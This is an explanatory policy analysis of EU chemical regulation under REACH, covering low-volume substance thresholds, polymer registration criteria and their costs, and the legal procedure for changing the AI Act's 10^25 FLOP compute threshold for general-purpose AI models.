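Some substances are far more potent than others, and tonnage does not measure this difference. If one milligram of a substance is enough to harm a person, 900 kilograms contain 900 million harmful doses. A substance that does harm only at one gram would need 900 tonnes to contain as many. REACH requires no registration for the first, but the second must be registered with the data required for the 100-to-1,000-tonne band. The comparison exaggerates the danger of both substances, because very little of either would ever reach anyone in a harmful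 dose, but the first is still a thousand times more potent than the second.

Experience with the old directive gives some reason to expect hazards among small-volume substances. According to the European Commission, systematic testing had identified about 70% of new substances as dangerous. Many of these were sold in modest quantities, since notification began at 10 kilograms. However, the legal category of "dangerous" was broad and included substances that irritate the skin or catch fire easily as well as those that cause cancer. The figure therefore shows that testing found hazards worth labelling, but not how many serious diseases earlier testing would have prevented.

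Mass may also understate the effects of nanomaterials, because particles interact with living tissue at their surface. For round particles of the same material, surface area per gram is inversely proportional to diameter, so 100 kilograms of powder with particles 20 nanometres across has the same total surface area as 10 tonnes with particles 2,000 nanometres across. The 2018 nanoform rules do not solve this problem, because they require extra data only from companies that already have to register. Since 2013, France has required yearly declarations of nanoparticle substances in quantities of 100 grams or more.

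The Commission's most ambitious recent statement on low volumes concerned carcinogens. Its 2020 Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability aimed to change REACH's information requirements so that authorities could identify all carcinogenic substances made in or imported into the EU, whatever the volume. Taken literally, this would have extended the requirements to quantities below one tonne, and it would have required amending REACH's articles. The Commission later shelved the revision of REACH, which was the main means of achieving this aim.

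It would also have been difficult to achieve. The classic test for carcinogenicity exposes rats or mice to a substance for most of their lives, and REACH does not require it automatically even at 1,000 tonnes. Laboratories can screen for genetic damage with quick tests on bacteria or cells, but these miss carcinogens that act in other ways. The Commission added to the data requirements in 2021 and 2022, but Kostić and Koekkoek report that the Dutch public health institute RIVM considered the shortcomings on carcinogens unresolved. If authorities cannot reliably identify carcinogens among substances already registered, a lower threshold would mostly add substances with the same missing information.

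The White Paper's best-known examples of harm also count against giving small volumes priority. Asbestos, benzene and the pesticide DDT caused their damage after companies had begun using them in large quantities. Earlier data might have prevented some of that damage, which is a reason to test substances before volumes grow. REACH partly does this by requiring registration before a company reaches one tonne, but it requires the more revealing tests only at 10 or 100 tonnes.

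### What ECHA learns without a registration

Authorities already receive some information about substances made in quantities below one tonne. The EU's regulation on classifying and labelling chemicals requires a manufacturer or importer to notify ECHA within a month of putting a hazardous substance on the market, whatever the quantity. The notification identifies the company and the substance and gives the substance's classification, for instance as a skin irritant or a suspected carcinogen. ECHA publishes the classifications in an inventory. REACH's rules on safety data sheets, authorisation and restrictions also apply below one tonne.

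These notifications are limited by what is already known. A company must look for existing information on its substance, but the regulation does not require it to run new tests for health or environmental effects. An untested substance may have no classification and therefore no notification. The European Environmental Bureau told Kostić and Koekkoek that the regulation's new hazard classes, such as the one for substances that disrupt hormones, are useful only if there is enough information to place substances in them.

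The notifications also do not report tonnage. If all ten importers of the solvent consider it hazardous, ECHA should hear from each of them, but it cannot tell from the notifications that nine tonnes arrive every year.

### The price of a lower threshold

The main objection to registering small volumes is that a test costs the same whether a company sells a kilogram of the substance or a thousand tonnes. In 2001 the European Commission estimated that the base set of tests cost about €85,000 per substance, and the packages of long-term tests roughly €250,000 and €325,000. Spread over ten years of sales, €85,000 adds 17 cents to each kilogram of a substance that sells 50 tonnes a year, but €17 to each kilogram of one that sells 500 kilograms a year. A maker of specialised dyes or laboratory chemicals might stop selling the product, and customers could then lose a harmless substance or switch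 to an older one with worse properties.

Companies that make or import the same substance can share the cost, so the ten solvent importers would each pay €8,500 for a base set. But many low-volume substances have only one supplier, and small companies, which made up more than 95% of the industry's firms in 2000, have less revenue to cover the cost.

The total cost would also be high. The Commission expected industry to spend about €2.1 billion on testing 30,000 existing substances over 11 years, an average of €70,000 each. That leaves around 70,000 inventory entries at or below one tonne, many of which were no longer sold. If half were on the market and each needed a base set, the tests would cost about €3 billion, more than all the testing planned for the larger volumes. A lighter dossier or cheaper test methods would reduce this considerably.

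The Commission relied on a break-even argument for the benefits. German government advisers had estimated that allergies cost Europe €29 billion a year, and testing would cost about €0.2 billion a year, so a reduction in allergies of less than 1% would cover the cost. This gives a reasonable sense of scale, but it assumes that testing would lead to measures that reduce allergies, and it concerns substances above one tonne. Testing substances made in smaller quantities is less likely to produce the same reduction, because far fewer people are exposed to them. RPA's later modelling for the Commission did try to estimate cases of disease avoided, but it covered data options for the 1-to-10-tonne band, not smaller volumes.

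Animal testing divides people who might otherwise agree on stricter rules. Thomas Hartung, who directs a centre for alternatives to animal testing at Johns Hopkins University, warned Kostić and Koekkoek that thoughtlessly extending requirements for low tonnages and polymers could sharply increase animal testing. A dossier for substances below one tonne could avoid this by relying on existing data and in vitro methods, but it would then provide little information about many of the long-term effects that make people want the dossier.

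ECHA already has more dossiers than it can examine closely. By early 2025 it had checked the content of 23% of all registrations, and of 34% of those above 100 tonnes. It told Kostić and Koekkoek that it saw no use in increasing the number of checks, because checks take a lot of staff time and a company may need two to five years to build a new dossier. Kostić and Koekkoek add that companies almost never keep their dossiers up to date. Tens of thousands of additional registrations would put more data in ECHA's database, but ECHA would not have more people to read it unless the law also provided money for staff.

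During the talks on revising REACH, the proposals for low tonnages did not go as far as changing the one-tonne threshold. The options Kostić and Koekkoek describe would have required more data from companies in the 1-to-10 and 10-to-100-tonne bands. Campaign groups supported these options as a better application of REACH's principle of "no data, no market", while VNCI, the Dutch industry association, wanted a proper assessment of whether the burden was proportionate.

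### South Korea's move from 100 kilograms to one tonne

South Korea recently raised the threshold for registering new substances to 1 tonne a year, as the EU had done two decades earlier. The change to K-REACH, South Korea's counterpart to REACH, took effect on 1 January 2025, and the previous threshold was 0.1 tonnes, as ChemLinked's *Global Chemical Compliance* (2025) reports. The amendment dates from 6 February 2024, according to ChemRadar's *South Korea Updates K-REACH Regulations, Easing Notification Requirements for New Chemical Substances* (2025), so companies had almost eleven months to prepare. The registration criteria are in Article 10 of the Act itself, so the legislature had to change the number.

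In South Korea, companies with 100 kilograms to one tonne of a new substance now have to notify it instead of registering it. ChemRadar's *South Korea Adjusts Volumes of New Substance Notification under K-REACH* presents this as easing the burden on business, and for most companies it probably does. But the government now also treats a new substance with unknown hazards as hazardous until someone identifies them, and it requires companies to take protective measures on that assumption. The warning label in the EU's 1992 directive was based on a similar idea.

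The other safeguard is that everyone notifying less than one tonne must now justify how they classified the substance, as CIRS Group's *South Korea Updates K-REACH Regulations, Easing Notification Requirements for New Chemical Substances* explains. Before 2025, companies notifying less than 100 kilograms were exempt from this, so the reform gave them more work even though it relaxed the rules overall. The justification can come from published studies, hazard assessments, the company's own data or computer models that predict a substance's properties from its structure. The environment minister may check whether the data are accurate.

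The Korean arrangement is a better model for the EU than a return to full dossiers from 10 kilograms. Under it, the authorities learn which small-volume substances are on the market and each classification requires a reason, while expensive tests are left for larger volumes. The presumption of hazard also gives companies a motive to investigate substances they believe are safe. It is not yet known how well this works, since the rules have applied for less than two years and officials can check predictions from computer models only to a limited extent.

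South Korea's rules also address the importer problem. According to the consultancy Product Compliance Institute's *South Korea* (2024), the authorities can designate a substance for registration once the country as a whole makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of it a year. The ten solvent importers, with nine tonnes between them, would not reach that threshold. Two more importers of the same size would bring the total to 10.8 tonnes, and the authorities could then require registration even though no single company had reached one tonne.

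## Should polymers be registered?

Article 2(9) of REACH exempts polymers from registration and evaluation at any tonnage, so lowering the one-tonne threshold would not require any polymer to be registered. The Commission paid for three studies on ending part of this exemption and drafted a method for choosing which polymers to register, but it never proposed the law needed to put the method into effect.

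*Assessing and managing environmental hazards of polymers* (Groh, Arp and colleagues, 2022) traces the usual legal definition of a polymer to an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in the early 1990s. Under this definition, more than half of the substance's weight must consist of molecules with at least three monomer units bound to another unit or reactant, and molecules of any one size must make up less than half. A polymer is therefore a mixture of chains of different lengths, and chemists describe it by its average molecular weight in daltons (Da). One dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom. A water molecule weighs 18 Da, while the chains in a plastic bag average tens of thousands.

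### Monomers instead of polymers

REACH covers polymers indirectly, through their ingredients. Under Article 6(3), a company that makes or imports a polymer must register a monomer in it if nobody further up the supply chain has done so, the monomer makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight, and the total quantity of the monomer is at least one tonne a year. For example, a company that imports 40 tonnes a year of a polymer containing 5% of a monomer by weight is importing two tonnes of that monomer, so it may have to register it. It would not have to if the monomer made up only 1% of the weight.

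A monomer dossier describes a small, often reactive molecule, and the finished polymer can behave very differently. The dossier also leaves out the additives that keep a polymer stable, which legally count as part of the polymer. According to *Comments to Wood and PFA Report on Polymer Registration* (2020), by the environmental groups ChemSec and EEB, polyethylene and polypropylene often contain 0.5% to 1% antioxidants. At those levels, half a million tonnes of polyethylene could contain at least 2,500 tonnes of antioxidant that the polymer's maker does not have to register. Other companies may have registered the same antioxidants, but nobody knows how often this happens.

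According to the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), legislators originally exempted polymers from registration because they considered polymers less hazardous than monomers and because there were so many different chains that registering them seemed too complicated. The first reason rests largely on molecular size. According to Cefic's *Action 5* (2025), an industry position paper, polymer molecules are often too big for organisms to absorb.

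Article 138(2) allows the Commission to propose registering polymers once it has found a "practicable and cost-efficient way of selecting polymers" based on sound technical and scientific criteria. It must first publish a report on the risks of polymers compared with other substances and on the need to register some of them. This is a harder test than REACH applies to other substances, whose registration does not depend on hazard. The Commission has to identify which polymers should be registered before it can require the data that would help it identify them.

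### The nine-step test

Studies for the Commission in 2012 and 2015 led to no change in the law. In 2019 the Commission hired the consultancies Wood and PFA to develop selection criteria, ways of grouping similar polymers, and an estimate of costs and benefits. They reported in 2020, and the Commission discussed the criteria with national authorities, industry and campaign groups. By April 2022 it had a draft with nine steps, which Groh and colleagues describe in detail. A company would go through the steps in order and stop at the first "yes".

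| Step | Is the polymer ... | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only an intermediate for making other polymers or articles, under strictly controlled conditions? | Reduced registration |
| 2 | a polyester made from monomers on an EU list? | No registration |
| 3 | fluorinated? | Registration |
| 4 | positively charged, or likely to become so in nature? | Registration |
| 5 | 1,000 Da or less on average, or rich in short chains? | Registration |
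| 6 | classified as hazardous under EU law? | Registration |
| 7 | between 1,000 and 10,000 Da, with reactive chemical groups of concern? | Registration |
| 8 | surface-active, like a detergent? | Registration |
| 9 | likely to break down into substances classified as hazardous? | Registration |

A polymer with nine "no" answers would not need to be registered. Step 4 has an exception for polymers with fewer than one charged group per 5,000 Da. At step 5, "rich in short chains" means that chains below 500 Da make up more than 2% of the polymer, or chains below 1,000 Da make up more than 5%. Short chains matter because they can enter cells more easily than long ones.

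A polymer's size would also have affected how much data a company had to provide once the polymer was selected. Under the scheme that followed the 2020 study, polymers up to 1,000 Da would have needed the most testing, while larger ones would have had much lighter requirements or none for some tests.

### A varnish resin and a plastic bag

Suppose a company makes 400 tonnes a year of an acrylic resin for varnish. The resin's chains average 3,000 Da, but 3% of its weight is in chains below 500 Da. The resin is not an intermediate or a polyester, contains no fluorine and carries no charge, so it reaches step 5. The company must register it because 3% exceeds the 2% limit at that step.

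Wood and PFA first proposed limits of 10% and 25% instead of 2% and 5%. Under the higher limits, the resin would have passed step 5. If it also had no hazard classification, reactive groups, surface activity or hazardous breakdown products, the company would not have had to register it. Yet 3% of 400 tonnes is 12 tonnes of small molecules a year, and a company selling that much of an ordinary substance must provide the data for REACH's second tonnage band.

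Polyethylene for plastic bags would probably pass all nine steps. It has very long, uncharged chains and few short ones. Sunlight breaks it down into small soluble products, and Groh and colleagues cite experiments in which this made the water around it more toxic. But step 9 counts only breakdown products that already have a hazard classification. None of the nine steps refers to volume, so the company making half a million tonnes would stay exempt.

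The same was true of most common plastics under the 2020 criteria. In *Statement on the registration of polymers under REACH*, Carney Almroth, Groh, Walker and colleagues (2021) named polypropylene, polystyrene, PVC, PET and polyamide as well as polyethylene. They wanted all polymers to be registered in stages, starting with those made in the largest quantities. Groh and colleagues later proposed an extra step for polymers with high production volumes and single-use or widely dispersed applications. Wood and PFA had decided against a volume criterion because it might cover many polymers. That objection is odd in a law that otherwise relies on volume, but it follows from Article 138(2), which requires polymers to be selected cost-efficiently.

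### How many polymers, and at what price?

Wood and PFA estimated that there were 200,000 polymers on the market and that half were of low concern. Their criteria would have selected 33,000, which companies could have grouped into 11,000 "unique" polymers, each with its own dossier, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation. Campaigners and scientists often said that only 6% of polymers would need registration. That figure seems to be based on the 11,000 dossiers, which would have covered about 17% of all polymers.

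The consultancy Ricardo, working for industry, estimated in Cefic's *Registering Low Molecular Weight Polymers* (2025) that the EU market had about 146,000 polymers, which would need about 55,800 registrations. That is five times as many registrations as Wood and PFA expected. Much of the gap probably comes from how the polymers were grouped. Ricardo combined polymers only if they had the same registry number or, where there was no number, the same ingredients and nearly the same molecular weight. Wood and PFA grouped them by similarity more generally.

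Neither count is reliable, because no company has to report its polymers to ECHA. Cefic's own position paper from the same year gives a total of 200,000 to 400,000, perhaps because Ricardo left out polymers that companies further down the supply chain tailor for their products. ChemSec and EEB warn that early counts can be far too high. In 2008 companies pre-registered about 145,000 ordinary substances under REACH, but by September 2020 they had registered only about 23,000. The comparison isn't exact, because pre-registration was free and companies had little reason to keep their lists short.

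The cost estimates diverge even more. Ricardo multiplied its number of registrations by two different average testing costs, one from the Wood and PFA study and one from its own survey of companies:

55,800 × €151,600 ≈ €8.5 billion

55,800 × €841,600 ≈ €47 billion

Wood and PFA's 11,000 dossiers would cost about €1.7 billion at the lower unit cost, assuming a similar mix of polymers. So the highest estimate is about 28 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from assumptions about how to group polymers and what a set of tests costs.

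Cefic's fact sheet gives only the high end of this range, more than €30 billion to register just the polymers up to 1,000 Da, and compares it with the industry's annual turnover of €80 billion. At Wood and PFA's unit costs, testing the same polymers would cost €5.7 billion. The €30 billion is a one-off cost. Spread over ten years, roughly the time companies had to register existing substances under REACH, it would be nearly 4% of turnover a year, and the lower figure would be about 0.7%. Ricardo described its work as a very rapid review, and its breakdown of the higher costs by tonnage band isn't independent evidence, because it takes its proportions from the Wood and PFA study.

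The benefits are even harder to estimate. ChemSec and EEB report that Wood and PFA found benefits greater than costs, both for registering selected polymers and for a broader scheme. They add that many benefits were not quantified, and that Wood and PFA thought the total was probably too low. The total may be too low, but the finding that benefits exceed costs also depends on Wood and PFA's lower estimate of testing costs. If Ricardo's unit costs were correct, the benefits would have to be several times larger than Wood and PFA's estimate of the costs to justify registration.

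### What the criteria could miss

Much of the scientific dispute is about the 1,000 Da limit. Regulators have long assumed that organisms absorb hardly any polymer molecules above this size, and that these molecules are therefore harmless. Groh and colleagues cite studies in which fish embryos and tadpoles absorbed larger molecules of polyethylene glycol, perhaps because the chains fold into a more compact shape. Some polymers might also cause harm without entering the bloodstream, for instance by inflaming the gut or disturbing its bacteria. Carney Almroth and colleagues suggested raising the limit to 1,500 Da for fluorinated polymers, which are compact for their weight.

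A more basic weakness is that Step 6 selects only polymers that already have a hazard classification. Few have one because companies have tested so few polymers. The step therefore misses harmful polymers that nobody has studied, even though the lack of data is a reason to study them.

Scientists also objected to the exemption for polyesters. Its rationale is that polyesters break down into their monomers, so a polyester made from safe monomers should be safe. But PET, the polyester in drinks bottles, lasts a long time in the environment, and polyester clothing sheds large numbers of fibres. Many polyesters also contain short ring-shaped chains whose toxicity is poorly understood.

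The best available defence of the usual "low concern" criteria is a 2009 OECD analysis of polymer data from national regulators. It supported the view that polymers meeting these criteria have insignificant effects on health and the environment, though it noted gaps in the data. It gives some support to a lighter regime for large, unreactive molecules, but it cannot settle the newer questions about long-term exposure and weathered plastic, because most hazard assessments of polymers have used short-term tests on fresh material.

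The 2022 draft met some of the critics' demands. It included the 2% and 5% limits on short chains that ChemSec and EEB had called for in 2020 and Carney Almroth and colleagues had called for again in 2021. It also selected all fluorinated polymers, which some industry scientists had argued were of low concern. But it kept the polyester exemption and did not count microplastics, the small fragments that larger plastics shed, as a hazard.

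Cefic replies that other laws already deal with many of these problems. It points to rules on single-use plastics, packaging, drinking water and materials in contact with food, and to the EU's 2023 restriction on microplastics deliberately added to products. According to the restriction's recitals on EUR-Lex, authorities assessed a whole group of polymers with the same size, solid state and extreme persistence. They therefore did not need a dossier on each one.

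This argument works well for plastic bags and bottles. Their best-known harm is litter, which waste law would probably reduce more than toxicity tests would. The argument is much weaker for water-soluble polymers, which companies use in detergents, cosmetics and wastewater treatment. These often go straight into the environment, where they are hard to detect. The proposal behind the 2023 restriction left them out because they did not pose the same long-term risk as solid particles. Steps 4 and 8 would have selected some of them. The Rethink Plastic Alliance, a coalition of environmental groups, complained that polyacrylamides used in making detergents would still be exempt.

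### Identity, tests and laboratories

Industry's first practical objection is that polymers are hard to identify. To share a dossier, companies must agree that they make the same substance, which is fairly easy for a solvent but difficult for a polymer. Two batches can contain the same monomers but differ in chain length, branching or the proportions of the ingredients, all of which can affect toxicity. A single standard registry number often covers several different polymers. In *REACH registration of polymers*, Vitis Regulatory, a consultancy that worked on the 2020 study, expects the two main challenges to be establishing identity and adapting the standard tests.

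According to the Food Packaging Forum, Chemical Watch journalist Andrew Turley suggested in 2020 that companies register the reaction that produces a polymer instead of each product. This would suit the chemistry better, but companies would still have to show that different products of the same reaction pose similar hazards.

Cefic argues that the existing tests suit small molecules and that, as far as it knows, nobody has validated the available non-animal methods for polymers. Registration could therefore increase animal testing while the EU is trying to end it. Laboratories might also lack the capacity to do the tests. In Cefic's *Economic Analysis of the Impacts of the Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability*, 11 testing facilities reported shortages that would cause delays, although the analysis suggested phasing in registration to soften the impact.

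Grouping polymers would reduce costs and animal tests, since companies could test one or two polymers in each group and apply the results to the rest. But Groh and colleagues doubt that anyone can define reliable groups yet, because so little information about the structure of the polymers in use is public. They would collect that information before defining groups.

### From registration to notification

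ChemSec and EEB had proposed something similar in 2020. Under their proposal, every company would notify ECHA of its polymers before full registration began, including those it considered harmless, and provide basic data on their structure, volume and uses. This would provide a real count of polymers and let outsiders check companies' decisions about which ones needed registration. By 2022 the Commission intended to require notification. Groh and colleagues welcomed the plan but thought the data it would collect were too limited.

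The cost of notification depends heavily on what companies must report. Cefic cites a Commission estimate of €750 to €4,000 per notification and assumes at least five companies for each polymer. For 200,000 polymers, that makes a million notifications, costing €0.75 billion to €4 billion in total. In slides for Cefic, Ricardo estimates a cost of up to €60,000 per polymer if companies had none of the required data, including more than €40,000 to identify what the polymer breaks down into. Dropping this requirement would make notification much cheaper, but authorities could then do little to check step 9.

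In 2025 notification began to look like a possible substitute for registration. On 3 April the Commission presented its latest ideas to national authorities, and EEB's *Too little, too late* reported that the Commission was debating whether to include polymer registration at all. According to Ricardo, the Commission planned to require notification of all polymers above one tonne a year and to develop criteria for registration. The first set of criteria dated from five years earlier. One option would have limited registration to polymers of 1,000 Da or less. That would have exempted larger polymers even if they were positively charged or surface-active, two of the properties the 2022 draft would have used to select polymers.

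Cefic opposed even a notification-only scheme, warning that duplicate entries would overwhelm ECHA's system. It wanted the Commission to identify gaps in existing law before adding any requirements for polymers. The consultancy H2 Compliance described a draft revision that still contained both notification and registration, so the Commission had not clearly chosen between them when it dropped the revision in April 2026. *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), by the flame retardant trade association pinfa, concluded that both requirements were abandoned or postponed for now.

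## How can the AI Act's compute threshold be changed, and has it been?

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is in an article of the law, like REACH's one-tonne threshold, but the AI Act's legislators also instructed the Commission to keep the number current. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed it, although France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold.

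### A duty with no deadline

Under Article 51(3), in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge a model's capabilities. It must do this "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In a recital, the legislators called 10^25 an "initial" threshold.

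"Shall" makes amending the threshold a duty, but "when necessary" largely lets the Commission decide when that duty arises. The Commission tends to describe it as a power. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the word "empowered", and a Commission FAQ on the Act lists the threshold among the parts the Commission can amend without the usual legislative procedure.

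The other example in that FAQ is the list of high-risk uses of AI in Annex III, which the Commission must review every year. It published its first review of that list and of the banned practices on 22 May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 51 sets no such timetable for the compute threshold. REACH's Article 138 has almost the opposite design, with deadlines for several reviews but no obligation to propose anything afterwards.

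The lack of a deadline would make it harder for a government to win a court case against the Commission for not updating the threshold. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting substances in biocides, such as disinfectants. The biocides law required those acts by December 2013. A government that wanted a new compute threshold would first have to prove that an update had become necessary, a technical judgement on which EU courts usually give the Commission wide discretion.

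### From draft to new number

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the current procedure. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. These experts do not vote, so they cannot hold up a draft as the REACH committee can. Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, and each has three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months. The act enters into force if neither objects within that period, or sooner if both say they won't.

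If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 March 2027, it could apply from early June, or from early September if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Drafting and consultation before adoption would add to this. By comparison, the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

The majorities needed for an objection are the same as for the REACH annexes, but under the AI Act Parliament and the Council can object for any reason. Even France and Germany together could not block a threshold they disliked without many allies, because they have about a third of the EU's population and two of its 27 governments. They also could not make the Commission propose one they preferred.

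The Commission has the power to change the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on this delegated power at least nine months before the period ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but a revocation does not undo delegated acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the power after the Commission had raised the threshold, the higher threshold would remain, and only a new law could change it.

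### What the Treaty reserves for legislators

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate the power to change only its "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The EU's Court of Justice treats an element as essential if deciding it requires political choices that belong to the legislature, such as how to weigh conflicting interests.

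By giving the Commission the power to amend the compute threshold, Parliament and the Council treated the number as non-essential. This is easier to defend for 10^25 FLOP than it would be for REACH's one tonne. A company below one tonne does not have to register, whereas the provider of a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP still has the basic duties, and one above it can contest the presumption. REACH's limits are fixed because the legislators of 2006 gave the Commission no power to amend the articles that contain them. The AI Act's threshold is also in an article, but the legislators let the Commission amend that one number.

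The Commission probably could not raise the threshold to a level that no developer could reach for decades, because that would in effect abolish the presumption that the legislators created. Replacing compute with a company's turnover would also be hard to justify, because Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend thresholds and supplement indicators, not to choose a different basis for the duties.

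The power's stated purpose also limits its use. The Commission may change the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and the Act does not mention lower costs for European companies as a reason. A Commission that wanted to reduce those costs would have to justify the new threshold on technical grounds. It could probably find some, because the Act defines the most capable models relative to one another.

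### Should the number go up or down?

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a threshold meant to cover every model at or above that level has to fall over time. However, the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models. As leading developers use more compute, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

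The two answers can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the best model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, that the compute needed to match it halves every year, and that after two years the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that still covered every model as good as the original would then be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. One that covered only models trained with about as much compute as the new leader would be 10^26 FLOP, 40 times as high.

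The two examples of technical progress in Article 51(3) also have different implications for the threshold. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. More efficient hardware leaves that number unchanged but makes each operation cheaper, so more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP and the leading ones can use far more.

In its guidelines, the European Commission judges "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with other models and expects the level to change over time. This reading mostly supports a higher threshold. If all developers adopt the same better algorithm, their models improve together, and the ones trained with the most compute are still likely to be the best. Efficiency gains justify a lower threshold mainly when one developer finds a method that the others lack and catches up with the leaders using much less compute.

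The problem with this reading is that a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. If it can help someone plan a serious cyberattack, it can probably still do so a year later, although defenders may have improved their own tools by then. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could give more weight to the harm a model can do and less to how it ranks against other models. So far, the Commission has adopted an interpretation that supports raising the threshold but has not raised it.

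### Contesting the presumption

A provider can avoid the effect of an outdated threshold on a single model by rebutting the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* page contains the rules, and the guidelines explain how it applies them.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects the company to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The company reports the compute to two significant figures and explains how it estimated it. To contest the presumption, it should include the model's benchmark results, or a forecast of them if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises providing details such as the model's architecture, parameter count and the tools it is expected to use.

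The company bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a company whose model was trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one whose model used 10^26. It will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a model harmless, because in its view the risk still exists and the measures are part of how the company should manage it.

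Before refusing, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and let it respond. After an acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, for instance because further training makes the model much more capable, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

This procedure is a poor substitute for updating the threshold. Each provider has to make its own case, and Article 52 reserves the procedure for models that "exceptionally" present no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If many ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP, a procedure meant for exceptions will have to handle routine cases.

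A provider has to submit its arguments against systemic-risk classification with the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. Article 52 provides for a later reassessment only if the Commission has designated the model individually. A model that was among the most advanced when its provider notified it therefore has no explicit way to lose the classification after newer models overtake it.

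### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also correct the threshold in the other direction by designating a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. It bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, several of which also appear in the European Commission's *Recital 111*. The Annex XIII criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Compute is also a criterion, but the Commission can designate a model based on the others.

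A second, much less discussed numerical presumption in the annex is that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This allows the Commission to consider how widely people use a model as well as how capable it is, but it does not classify the model automatically. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes measuring reach by the number of people who interact directly with a model. Some harms, such as biased answers, can grow with that number even if the model's abilities are unremarkable.

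Autonomy may matter more in the next few years. The European Commission notes in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates models that power AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. Training compute does not directly measure these features. The Commission can also amend Annex XIII by delegated act, under the same procedure as for the threshold.

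Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Act's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whom the rules bar from ties to AI providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The AI Office then has two weeks to process a complete alert and decide whether to investigate or close it, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules.

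Designation is especially important because, under its guidelines, the Commission recognises only two triggers for notification until it adopts a delegated act on thresholds, benchmarks or indicators: exceeding 10^25 FLOP, or using enough additional compute to modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On this reading, a company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as the best ones would not have to notify anyone. The Commission or the panel would have to notice the model, and the heavier duties would begin only when the Commission told the company that it had designated the model.

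A company can ask for a reassessment six months after such a designation if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No list appears to be public yet, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the Commission has designated a model or accepted a rebuttal.

### The 10^23 indicator

The Commission has already changed a different compute threshold, the one that helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. That threshold appears only in the Commission's guidelines. The draft guidelines, released for consultation in April 2025, set it at 10^22 FLOP. Some of the examples behind the draft were models that universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. It therefore raised the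 threshold to 10^23 FLOP in the final version of July 2025.

The Commission based the new figure on a recital that describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. With the usual formula for training compute, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

Parliament and the Council had no veto over this change. The Commission presented an earlier version to the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, but did not need its approval. The drawback of this flexibility is that the number has little legal force. The Commission gives the example of a model that uses 10^24 FLOP but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

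| Rule | Where it is | How it can change | Veto for Parliament or Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP for presumed high-impact capabilities | Article 51 of the AI Act | Delegated act | Yes |
| Criteria for designating a model | Annex XIII to the AI Act | Delegated act | Yes |
| 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models | Commission guidelines | New guidelines | No |
| One tonne for registration | Article 6 of REACH | New law | Both must agree to it |

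The Commission can't change the 10^25 figure through its guidelines, but it can affect how many models have the heavier duties. It uses the guidelines to explain which operations count towards the total and what evidence it expects in a rebuttal. If it counted fewer operations or accepted rebuttals more readily, fewer models would have those duties. Neither Parliament nor the Council could object in advance, though a provider or a rival could still challenge the result in court.

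### The political record since 2023

The threshold was a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and paid little attention to the models behind them. According to Uuk, the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI in November 2021, the French presidency developed the idea in 2022, and Parliament adopted a position with several tiers of duties in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk tier in December 2023.

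Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, presents this history as evidence that EU lawmaking can adapt to new technology. The history supports that claim for the negotiations, when legislators could still rewrite the whole text, but it is weaker evidence for the years since, when the Commission has been responsible for adapting the rules.

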